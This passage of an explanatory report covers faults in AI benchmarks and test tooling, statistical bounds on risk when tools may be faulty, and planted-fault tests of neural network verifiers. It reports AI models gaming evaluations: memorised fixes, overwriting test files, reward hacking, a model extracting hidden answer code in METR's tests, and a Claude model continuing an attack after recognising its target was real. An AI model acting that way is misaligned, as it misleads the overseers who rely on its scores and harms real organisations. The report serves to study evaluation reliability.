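An audit of failed problems will mostly turn up false alarms. OpenAI also had more reason to look for these, because they lower the scores of its own models. Finding false passes requires examining the fixes that passed. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who did this and found that models could pass 5.2% of the SWE-bench Verified problems without a correct fix. As a result, 24% of the top 50 places on the public leaderboard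 were wrong.

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but it withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these under a researcher's supervision, and 200 were classed as broken. Engineers also reviewed the 286 tasks, five to each task, and classed 249 as broken.

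Most of the faults again made tests too strict or instructions too vague, but some tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The agents put about 30 tasks in this group and the engineers about 69, their largest disagreement. It is also the one that matters most for safety, because these tasks can produce false passes. The true number could be higher, since neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had let through.

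The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, or about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, the minimum is 105. The model may have benefited from a lax test, guessed the requirements of a strict one, or already had the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history.

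The harness can produce errors even when the tests are sound. OpenAI notes that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail just because of the operating system or Python version. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many such benchmarks, uses only the 484 of the 500 Verified problems that it has validated on its own computers, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

The answer key can be wrong even for mathematics problems with a single right answer, which should be easier to grade. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After human review, the corrected edition of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems and kept 338, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*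 (2026).

Errors in an answer key should mostly cause false alarms, because a correct answer gets no credit and a wrong one gets credit only if it happens to match the key's error. The corrected scores fit this explanation. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news digest that relays Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose across the board and that the models' ranking stayed broadly similar.

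### Tests that an agent can pass by doing nothing

An *agent* is a language model that can take actions, such as running programs or changing a booking. Its grader usually checks the final state, and there may be many ways to reach that state without doing the task. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks for agents. Seven had tasks that an agent could complete without the ability being tested, or couldn't complete even with it. Seven, a partly different set, had graders whose verdicts didn't reliably match whether the agent had done the task. The table lists some of the faults that Zhu and colleagues measured.

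| Benchmark | Fault | Effect | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | On deliberately impossible tasks, an unchanged booking counts as success | An agent that does nothing passes 38% of tasks | False pass |
| SWE-Lancer | The agent can overwrite the files that contain the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything | False pass |
| KernelBench | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | Share of correct programs overstated by 31 percentage points | False pass |
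| CVE-Bench | An attack counts as successful if the command SLEEP appears in a log, even if it never ran | Success rate overstated by 32.5 percentage points | False pass |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score understated by 28 percentage points | False alarm |

τ-bench includes impossible tasks, such as requests to change a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The correct response is to leave the booking alone. An agent that returns an empty reply also leaves it alone, without looking up the ticket or applying any rule. Because the grader checks the booking, it can't distinguish a correct refusal from no attempt. The empty-reply agent outscored an agent based on GPT-4o, which passed 35% of the tasks.

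Most of the faults in the table are false passes, while OpenAI's audits found mainly false alarms, probably largely because their methods differed. OpenAI started from tasks that good models failed, whereas Zhu and colleagues also tested agents that couldn't have the ability in question, to see whether they passed. Running an agent that does nothing is an easy way to test a grader, and any team could do it before trusting a score.

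The effect of a wrong verdict on safety depends on the purpose of the test. CVE-Bench measures how well an agent can break into websites. When a company uses it to check whether a model is dangerous, CVE-Bench's lenient grader makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A grader that wrongly rejected successful attacks would be worse, because it would make a capable attacker look harmless. OpenAI uses benchmark results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, so tests that reject correct work can make a model seem safer than it is.

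### Why the errors favour some systems

A fault in a grader is usually specific, and some systems gain more from it than others, which can make a benchmark's ranking unfair. A faulty benchmark would still rank systems fairly, as FrontierMath seems to have done, if the grader's mistakes were random noise that affected every system equally.

The carmaker could have this problem without anyone cheating. Suppose it compares two detectors in a simulator whose contact calculation omits children. In 1,000 encounters, detector A misses 20 pedestrians, all adults, and detector B misses 30, including 20 children. The car hits everyone the detector misses, but the simulator reports 20 collisions for A and only 10 for B. The carmaker picks B, the more dangerous detector, because the simulator didn't count the collisions with children.

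The effect tends to grow with more candidates, since one of them is more likely to have failures that the grader misses. Training is a much more intensive form of selection. In reinforcement learning, a program repeatedly adjusts a model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent, and the score may come from a grader much like those above. If the score came from τ-bench's airline grader, a model that gave up immediately would receive 38% of the available reward. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so a model can learn to exploit a grader's errors without any intention to deceive. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. A detection rate measured on one system may therefore not hold for another, especially one trained or chosen with the same grader.

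SWE-bench Verified is a real example of unequal errors. Its overly strict tests reject a correct fix from a model that has only the problem description, but a model that has memorized the original fix can pass them. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software, which was correct and suggests that the model passed from memory.

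More capable agents can also look for faults in a test while taking it. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

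The measured horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts. If METR counts them as failures, its standard practice, the estimate is 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. If METR leaves them out, several of the most informative long tasks have no data, and the estimate becomes 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. If METR counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

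Counting cheating as failure can make the estimate too low or too high. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. But METR can mark down only the cheating it detects, so any undetected cheating pushes the figure up. METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. Because its own measurement was in doubt, METR, an independent evaluator, had to base this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the model's developer.

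Fixing the faults we find may not solve the problem. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A monitor for cheating is also a grader, and training a model until the monitor flags nothing selects for cheating it can't detect as well as for honesty.

### When the test itself does damage

A fault in a test environment can also harm people who have nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which its Claude models had to break into fictional computer systems. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but they did have it, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner. In six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, a model reached real systems, and three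 organisations suffered break-ins. Anthropic considers this closer to a failure of the harness and operations than of the models, although one model carried on after recognising that its target was real.

The carmaker would face a similar hazard if a harness meant for a simulated brake were connected to a real car. The team would have to confirm the connections before the first run, because checking the verdicts afterwards would not be enough. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April 2026, but the company discovered it in late July, when it reviewed its records after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by OpenAI's models. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed anything.

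## How much a possible tool fault weakens a passed test

The carmaker's simulator has run 30,000 encounters and reported no dangerous failure. A faulty simulator, harness or grader could have produced the same report, so the team must work out how much that possibility should lower its confidence. We can calculate this with probability theory by first assuming flawless tools and then adding one doubt at a time.

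### If every tool works

Let p be the chance that the car fails dangerously in an encounter drawn at random from its expected use. One run is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. We would practically never see 30,000 clean runs if p were 1 in 1,000, but we would see them 74% of the time if p were 1 in 100,000.

Statisticians usually reject every value of p that would give the observed result less than 5% of the time. The largest value not rejected is the *95% upper confidence bound*. It solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 30,000 runs, the bound is 1 in 10,000. If 2,000 of the runs had crashed before the car reached the pedestrian, the bound would be 3/28,000, or about 1 in 9,300.

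*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives a similar example. In it, a *demand* is an occasion when a safety system has to act, such as an encounter with a pedestrian. If a system handles 4,602 demands without failure, its owner can be 99% confident that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000. This holds only if the tests resemble real use and the oracle reports every real failure and no false ones.

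The runs must also be independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) warns that assuming independence can make a claim extremely optimistic, though it does not always do so. In the carmaker's harness, a setting left over from one run could affect the next thousand runs.

### If the tool misses some failures

Suppose the tool reports each real failure with probability d, its *detection rate*, and misses the rest at random. The chance of a reported failure in one run is then p × d. A clean campaign shows that p × d is at most about 3/n, so p is at most about 3/(nd).

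At a detection rate of 90%, the carmaker's bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 9,000. At 50% it is 1 in 5,000, and at 10% it is 1 in 1,000. More runs can make up for missed failures. At a detection rate of 50%, 60,000 clean runs support the same bound as 30,000 with a perfect tool.

Engineers can estimate d by planting known faults, but the right value is hard to find because it depends on how the detector fails as well as on the tool. A team that has seen no failures doesn't know how its detector fails. With the simulator that overlooks children, d is 0.9 if 90% of the detector's failures involve adults, and the formula works. If the detector fails only with children, d is 0 and no number of runs gives a bound.

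Ammann, Brilliant and Knight reached a similar conclusion for software in general in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*. Testers who miss some failures can still establish very low bounds on the failure probability, but they can't always raise their confidence in such a bound as high as they like unless they make very strong assumptions about how well they detect errors. Ammann and his co-authors think those assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice.

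### If one fault voids every run

Some faults ruin the whole campaign. If the harness loaded last month's detector, the 30,000 runs contain no information about the new one. Let q be the probability that the tooling is wrong in this way, given everything the team has observed, and let r be the chance of a dangerous failure per encounter in that case. If p is the failure probability when the tooling is right, the total risk per encounter is

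(1 − q) × p + q × r, which is at most p + qr.

If the team has no other evidence about the detector, it has to allow for r = 1, a car that hits the pedestrian every time. With p = 0.0001 and a 1% doubt about the tooling (q = 0.01), the bound is then 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101, or about 1 in 100. That is about a hundred times weaker than the bound of 1 in 10,000 the team could claim with no doubt about the tooling.

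Nobody believes the car would hit everyone, but the team needs evidence to put a lower number in the formula. It could drive the real car at a dummy pedestrian 300 times on a test track, with people watching. If these trials are representative and the car always brakes in time, the 3/n rule gives 3/300 = 0.01. Using this as r lowers the total to 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0002.

The table shows what happens if the team runs more simulations instead. It keeps q at 0.01 throughout.

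| Clean simulated runs | p | Bound with r = 1 | Bound with r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| 300,000 | 0.00001 | 0.01001 | 0.00011 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.010001 | 0.000101 |

Adding more runs cannot lower the bound below q × r, because every run uses the same tool, which may be faulty. With r = 1, a hundred times as much simulation lowers the bound by only 1%, while 300 track trials lower it by 98%.

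*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same reasoning to scientific reports about catastrophes. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

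They argue that doubt should push the estimate up, even though a flaw could mean that the true risk is lower than the report's figure. When that figure is extremely low, almost any other value is higher. For a moderate risk, the correction hardly matters.

Safety engineers have the same problem with new aircraft. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) consider a claim that the chance of an accident is at most 1 in a billion per demand. If the assessor is 99% sure of the claim, and sure that the chance is at most 1 in 1,000 even if the claim is false, then the overall chance of an accident is at most about 1 in 100,000 per demand. Proving a lower figure with the same 99% confidence would not reduce the worst-case risk in early operation.

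*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) recommends "backup claims", which limit the risk if the main claim turns out to be wrong. The carmaker's track trials would support one, but a second batch of runs on the same simulator would not, because a backup claim has to hold when the main evidence fails.

### What a pass reveals about the tool

The definition of q includes "given everything the team has observed" because a pass is evidence about the tool. A broken tool that passes everything is more likely to produce a pass than a working tool is.

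Suppose 20% of 100,000 projects like the carmaker's have an unsafe system. A working test catches 99.9% of unsafe systems and passes all safe ones. If every project has a working test, all 80,000 safe systems and 20 of the 20,000 unsafe ones pass. The probability that a system that has passed is unsafe is then 20/80,020, or 0.025%.

Now suppose that in 1% of the projects, chosen at random, the tool passes every system. Those projects contain 200 unsafe systems, and all of them pass. The working tests in the other projects still pass about 20 unsafe systems. The probability that a system that has passed is unsafe is now 220/80,220, or 0.27%, eleven times as high as before. A better test would hardly help, because even if the working tests caught every unsafe system, the 200 would still pass and the probability would be 0.25%.

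With the same numbers, we should think it slightly more likely after a pass that the tool is broken. All 1,000 projects with a broken tool are among the 80,220 that pass, so the chance rises from 1% to 1.25%. The increase is small because most of the systems were safe and we expected them to pass.

If 90% of the systems were unsafe, a pass would be much more suspicious. Only about 9,990 projects with working tools would pass, along with the same 1,000 with broken ones. Of the projects that passed, 9.1% would have a broken tool and 9.0% would have an unsafe system. So if the carmaker's detector had failed every earlier test and then suddenly passed, the team should inspect the simulator before trusting the result.

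### A confidence bound is not a failure probability

The calculation above used 0.0001 as the failure probability when the tooling is right, but that number is a 95% confidence bound. If p were above 0.0001, a clean campaign would happen less than 5% of the time. The bound doesn't give the chance of a failure in the next encounter or limit how bad the detector could be if the bound is wrong.

To get a probability, we have to combine the claim with the doubt about it. Suppose an expert thinks that the failure probability is at most p but has a doubt x that this is true. The most pessimistic belief compatible with this statement is that the failure probability is exactly p if the claim is true and 1 if it is false. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

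(1 − x) × p + x × 1 = x + p − xp.

Bishop and colleagues derived this bound to test an argument they had seen in safety cases. During the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, experts couldn't agree that the software in its main protection system failed on at most 1 in 10,000 demands. At one stage they seemed to reason that, because they were reasonably confident in 1 in 10,000, they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as the true value.

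For the bound to stay below 0.001 when p is 0.0001, x must be below about 0.0009, so the experts would have to be 99.91% confident in the stronger claim. With the same p, the carmaker's x of 0.05 gives a bound of 0.0501, or about 1 in 20, which is far above 0.001.

That is far too pessimistic if the 30,000 runs were real, since a car that always fails could not have passed them. Bishop and colleagues therefore work out the most pessimistic belief consistent with both the expert's statement and a series of clean tests. In one of their examples, an expert is 99% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.0005. The bound is 0.0105 before any tests and 0.00057 after 50 clean tests. It never falls below 0.0005, because the expert has not said how likely any lower value is.

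The same method supports the carmaker's 0.0001 as a fair value for p. Suppose that before the campaign, other evidence had made the team 95% confident that the failure probability was at most 0.0001. After 30,000 runs without a failure, the most pessimistic estimate of the chance of failure in the next encounter is 0.000101. If the team was only 50% confident beforehand, the estimate is 0.000109.

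But this method assumes a perfect oracle. If the simulator may have passed every run regardless of how the detector performed, the clean runs can't rule out a terrible detector, and x has to be the doubt about the tooling. If that doubt is 0.01, the bound is 0.0101 again.

### Software that may be perfect

Testing can't establish the failure probabilities that aircraft and some other systems need. If n clean tests bound the failure probability at 3/n, a claim of one in a billion would take three billion clean tests. Another approach is to ask how likely a program is to have no dangerous faults.

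Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, credits Bev Littlewood with the idea of *perfect* software, meaning software that will never fail, however long people use it. This is more than correctness, because a program can meet its written requirements and still fail if the requirements are wrong. Only imperfect software can fail, and at worst it fails on every demand, so the chance of failure on a demand is at most the probability that the software is imperfect.

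That bound is more useful when a system has two *channels*, separate subsystems that can each prevent an accident. At Sizewell B, either channel could shut down the reactor. The main one had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to believe it had no faults, while the backup was hard-wired and much simpler.

We can't normally multiply the failure probabilities of two channels to find the chance that both fail. Some demands are harder than others, so if one channel fails, the demand was probably hard and the other channel is more likely to fail too. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) avoid this problem when a complex channel, A, is paired with a channel, B, that is simple enough to be "possibly perfect".

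1. The system fails only if both channels fail, which requires B to be imperfect.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. B is either perfect or not, whatever demand comes next. If we know the chance that A fails and the chance that B is imperfect, learning that B is imperfect tells us nothing more about whether A will fail on this demand.
4. The chance that the system fails is therefore at most the chance that A fails times the chance that B is imperfect.

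Nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, and a mistake that affects both channels, such as a misunderstood safety requirement, could make both estimates too low. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for such mistakes. In their example, A fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, and C is 0.00001. The total is 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002. If both channels became a hundred times better, the total would still be slightly above 0.00001, because C would not change.

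The figure for A has to include doubt about the test oracle. If there is a 1% chance that the oracle passes everything, A's figure rises from 0.001 to about 0.011, and the total rises to 0.00012, six times its previous value. A pedestrian detector could only be channel A, since nobody could plausibly claim that it will never miss anyone.

Tests alone provide little evidence that B is perfect. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) explain that a program with a tiny failure probability could also pass a long run of tests. Under the most pessimistic assumptions, even infinitely many tests without a failure would not raise confidence in perfection. They suggest claiming "quasi-perfection" instead, which means a failure probability so low that the system will probably never fail in its lifetime. For a reactor channel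 that faces about 100 demands in 50 years, a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand would give a 99% chance of no failure.

### What can go wrong with a proof

A mathematical proof is much better evidence of perfection than a series of tests, but how much better depends on the chance that the proof is wrong or proves the wrong thing. Rushby lists three such hazards.

The requirements may be wrong. Rushby regards this as the main cause of failure in safety-critical systems, but he leaves it out of his estimate because a wrong requirement would undermine the whole safety case and not just the proof.

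Someone may also translate the requirements or the design into mathematics badly. The formal statements can contradict each other, as in the property file with a minimum brightness above the maximum, and a tool can prove anything from a contradiction. The statements can be consistent but mean something other than what the engineer intended. They can also leave something out, such as the difference between the program the tool analysed and the one that runs in the car.

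Finally, the verification tool may be unsound. Rushby ranks this concern last, after wrong formal statements and incomplete ones, although people outside the field tend to worry about it most. He bases the ranking on personal experience. All the major tools had had some flaws, but he knew of no false proof that had come into wider use.

Rushby also suggests probabilities an assessor might accept after careful checking: about 1 in 10,000 for wrong formal statements, about the same for gaps in the analysis, and 1 in 100,000 or less for an unsound tool. The last figure applies only if the tool has a small core that people trust or have verified, or if separate programs check its proofs. He doesn't derive these figures from error counts.

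His ranking probably doesn't hold for today's neural network verifiers, because he was writing about mature tools for proving properties of small, simple programs. Even α,β-CROWN's one error in about 3,000 competition answers is some thirty times his allowance of 1 in 100,000 for an unsound tool. One error is too few to give a reliable rate, and it may not have been a false proof, but the carmaker still couldn't justify his figure from such a record. By the 3/n rule, it would need about 300,000 proofs checked by other means, with none found false.

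### Two channels and two pieces of evidence

The product rule can also be applied to evidence, but only if the possible faults are independent. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator is faulty and an independent 1% chance that the track trials were flawed, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* describes the intuition behind combining evidence. A system with two different versions of its software should be more reliable than either version, so an argument with two separate "legs" should give more confidence than either leg.

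The proof for channels A and B doesn't justify multiplying the doubts about the two legs, though two legs may well be better than one. The proof relies on the fact that whether A fails depends on the next demand, while whether B is perfect does not. Whether the simulator has a fault and whether the track trials have a flaw are both settled before the car goes into service. The team would need a separate reason to think that one is no more likely when the other is present. The two could be linked if, for example, the same engineers planned both and forgot wheelchair users each time.

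Two pieces of evidence also often support different claims, unlike two channels, which do the same job. A verifier may prove that tiny changes to an image can't make the system miss a pedestrian. That proof doesn't show that the car brakes for a pedestrian who steps out at dusk, so it can't replace a simulator test of that claim if the simulator turns out to be faulty.

Even if the team could justify multiplying the doubts, the resulting 1 in 10,000 would be the chance that both pieces of evidence are unsound, not the chance of a failure. The backup channel at Sizewell B can shut down the reactor when the main one fails, but a test report can't stop a car. The 1 in 10,000 would therefore enter the formula as q, and with p = 0.0001 and r = 1, the total risk would be at most 0.0002.

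### Where the number for q comes from

All of these bounds depend on q, and critics can fairly object that q has to be guessed, because nobody has built many versions of the carmaker's simulator and counted how many had a fatal bug.

Statistics on comparable mistakes exist, but they don't fit simulators very well. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also calculate from studies of hospital drug charts that about 1–2% of doses are wrong. They conclude that 1 in 1,000 is not an unreasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in a simple calculation. A simulator contains many calculations, which makes a fault more likely, but people also use it every day and repair the faults they notice.

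Better data may come from the history of safety claims. Strigini (2023) urges engineers to study how often past claims were wrong, for each kind of system and claim. In 2025 he announced a report on airworthiness directives, the orders that require airlines to correct unsafe aircraft. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses the record of earlier systems produced by the same development process. A company that has built ten simulators could do something similar if it found out which were faulty.

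Another reply is that the team doesn't need a complete set of beliefs. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an expert starts with a *prior*, a probability for every possible value of the unknown quantity, and few people can honestly supply one. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, the method behind the calculations of Bishop and colleagues, needs only part of a prior. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes an assessor who gives probabilities only for ranges of values that strong evidence supports. The method then finds the worst result that any prior consistent with these probabilities would give.

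This answers only part of the objection. The team no longer has to say how likely each possible failure probability is, but it must still say how confident it is that the simulator works, and the method can't correct for overconfidence. Salako and Muhammad also stress that the results are conservative only for a particular claim and statistical model. The worst-case prior for the next encounter differs from the one for the next thousand, so each claim needs its own calculation. If the runs are not independent, even small departures from the model can change the result significantly.

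A team that can't estimate q can still use the formula to work out how small q would have to be. Suppose the carmaker wants to claim a total risk of at most 0.0002, and p is 0.0001. With no other evidence, r is 1 and q must be at most 0.0001, so the team has to be 99.99% sure of its tooling. With the track trials, r is 0.01 and 99% is enough. An assessor may not know q but can probably tell that a simulator with a history of bugs doesn't justify 99.99% confidence.

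Developers of AI systems are starting to make claims of this size. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a trial safety case for a coding agent at RobotCorp. The case's main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. The case is only an argument that RobotCorp could support this claim once it has put controls in place and gathered the evidence. Without a backup claim, RobotCorp would have to be more than 99.99% sure of its whole argument, including every grader it relied on.

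*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines one fragment of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. It conjectures that developers would struggle to reach high confidence in the individual claims at the bottom of the argument, and that high confidence in the whole argument would be even harder to reach. That fragment needed all of its claims to be true, and the paper notes that an argument with several different lines of support might justify more confidence.

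## Measuring what a tool misses by planting known faults

The carmaker's bound depends on the detection rate of its tooling, the share of real failures that the tooling reports. The team can measure this rate by deliberately causing failures, called *planted faults*, and counting how many the tooling reports. The 30,000 clean runs can't be used to measure it, because a run looks clean whether the detector worked or the tooling missed a failure.

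### Sixty planted failures

The team first needs encounters that must end in a dangerous failure. It can make a copy of the detector that never reports a pedestrian and let that copy control the brake. At 16 metres per second, the car reaches a pedestrian 40 m ahead in 2.5 seconds. Braking at 8 metres per second squared would have stopped it within 16 m, so the car could have avoided the collision, which makes it a dangerous failure. The team should work out the expected result by hand, because a faulty simulator could get both the run and the expected result wrong, as in Canedo's test of holding patterns.

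The team then mixes 60 such encounters into the 30,000 ordinary ones, about one in every 500, and sends them through the same scripts. The final report should list 60 failures. Spreading them out helps because a setting left over from run 12,000 affects only later runs. The harness should also load the blind copy in the usual way. If it keeps loading last month's detector instead, the car brakes and the planted failures don't appear. Reviewers shouldn't know which recordings show planted encounters, or they may look harder at those. The ordinary encounters also check for false alarms, since a tool that always reported a failure would catch all 60.

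If the tooling misses a share u of failures like these, it catches all m planted ones with probability (1 − u)ᵐ. The calculation for clean runs has the same form, so the 95% upper bound on u is about 3/m. If the tooling catches 60 out of 60, the bound is 0.05, which makes the detection rate at least 0.95. Dividing the carmaker's bound by this rate raises it from 1.00 to 1.05 in 10,000. The table uses the exact formula, which gives a slightly lower bound on u than 3/m when m is small.

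| Planted faults, all caught | Detection rate at least | Bound on dangerous failures per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 1.35 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 300 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

The combined claim is less certain than either of its parts. The bound from the 30,000 runs has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, and so does the bound from the planted faults. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10%, so the joint confidence is at least 90%. To claim 95%, the team can use 97.5% confidence for each part, which gives a combined bound of about 1.31 in 10,000.

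A single miss has little effect on the bound. With 59 of 60 planted faults caught, the detection rate is at least 0.92 and the bound is 1.08 in 10,000. But the team should find out why the tooling missed that fault and repair the tooling. It then needs new planted faults, because the repair was aimed at a fault in the old set.

### Sixty failures of which kind?

The 3/m rule assumes that the planted faults resemble the detector's real failures. Suppose the simulator overlooks children, and the team draws its 60 planted encounters from a mix in which 10% involve a child. The chance that none of the 60 involves a child is 0.9⁶⁰, or 0.2%, so the test will almost certainly expose the bug. If the simulator instead overlooks wheelchair users, who appear in 1% of encounters, the chance that none of the 60 includes one is 55%. If the team planted 60 failures for each group it worries about, the rate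 of 0.95 would hold for each group separately, even if all the detector's real failures involved that group.

The blind copy also leaves part of the simulator untested. Suppose the simulator draws pedestrians with unrealistically sharp outlines at dusk. The blind copy still hits all 60 pedestrians, and the tooling reports every collision. But the real detector, which would miss some people at dusk on a real road, finds them all in the simulator. The planted failures show that the tooling reports simulated collisions, but not that failures on the road would also happen in the simulator. To test that, the team needs a detector with a weakness already confirmed on a test track, to check whether the weakness reappears in the simulator.

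### Counterexamples that attacks don't find

For a neural network verifier, the planted fault is an input that breaks the property being checked. This input must be hard to find because many verifiers begin with an *attack*, a quick search for a counterexample, and try to prove the property only if the attack fails. If the attack finds the planted input, the verifier correctly answers "violated" and the test never reaches the code that produces proofs.

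Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained networks to contain counterexamples that attacks miss. The inputs are random lists of 10 numbers or random images of 5 × 5 pixels, each randomly assigned one of two labels. The property is that the label stays the same when each number in the input changes by up to 0.2 or 0.5, depending on the network. For half of the inputs, the researchers picked a counterexample near a corner of the permitted region, where every number has changed by at least 98% of the allowed amount.

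The training has two conflicting goals. At the planted point, the network should give the wrong label, with a score no more than 0.01 above the right label's. Everywhere else, it should resist attack. The training program therefore repeatedly attacks the network and teaches it the right label for whatever the attacks find. New corrections tend to undo old ones, so the program also keeps repeating the attacks from the last 300 rounds. When the researchers turned off this repetition for one type of network, they got no hidden counterexamples.

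The researchers then ran much stronger attacks, one of them with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every planted counterexample the attacks found. Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 remained, spread over 25 of the 26 networks. The researchers also added 260 ordinary cases so that developers couldn't assume every case had a planted counterexample. The regions that produce wrong answers are very small. In two networks they measured, changing each number in a counterexample by less than 0.001 was enough, on average, to restore a correct answer.

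Three well-known verifiers reported "proven" on some of these cases. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT can each split a problem by neuron or by input, and the table gives results for both methods.

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 by neuron, 7 by input | Average pooling | Wrong assumption about block spacing, since repaired |
| NeuralSAT | 10 by neuron, 4 by input | Average pooling | The same |
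| Marabou 2023 | 29 | Vision transformers and one network with tanh neurons | Unknown |
| Marabou 2024 | 0 | None | |
| PyRAT | 0 | None | |

Average pooling shrinks an image by replacing each block of pixels with its average. The blocks usually lie side by side, but they can also overlap or leave gaps. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT share a library whose pooling code was written only for blocks that lie side by side. When the blocks overlapped or left gaps, the code computed wrong ranges without warning. Zhou and colleagues sent their cases to the library's developers, who fixed the bug, and the fix went into both verifiers.

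Marabou's developers suspected that the bug was in the connection to the optimiser Gurobi, as they had after the 2023 competition, but the specific cause remained unknown. The clean result of the 2024 version doesn't show that they had removed the bug, because that version can't read vision transformers and produced neither a proof nor a counterexample on the 18 cases planted in tanh networks.

### Why a timeout is no evidence

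PyRAT could read the networks in 186 of the 206 planted cases, but it reached no verdict on any of them within the 100-second limit. It therefore gave no false proofs and found no counterexamples. A program that always printed "unknown" would have the same record, so these cases don't support the 1.6% upper bound on missed violations that the 3/m rule would give for m = 186.

If a verifier runs out of time, it may stop before a bug in its proof code produces a wrong answer. The same bug might produce one when the carmaker gives the verifier an easier network, on which it finishes. So m should include only planted cases on which the tool reached a verdict. For PyRAT, m was 0, which gives no bound, though its proofs may all be correct.

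The same thing happened in the 2026 competition, which used a new SoundnessBench set of 60 cases. Ladner and colleagues list 14 correct proofs for CORA, no counterexamples and no errors, so CORA had no credited or penalised answer on the other 46. Vibecheck also had no errors, but it found 39 counterexamples, which is much better evidence. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and made one error, its only one in the main track, on a benchmark its own developers had proposed.

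Timeouts also limit how small a bug the planted cases can reveal. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by making them shrink the permitted region and the ranges inside the network. On the four networks they used, the first false proof appeared only after they shrank everything by 26% to 50%, so a verifier that shrank its ranges by 20% would have passed. Even a small cut leaves out the planted inputs, which lie near the edge of the region, but the remaining problem was probably still too hard for the verifiers to finish. In another experiment, the researchers made the verifiers split the problem into parts and skip some of them. The verifiers had to skip at least 38% of the parts to produce a false proof.

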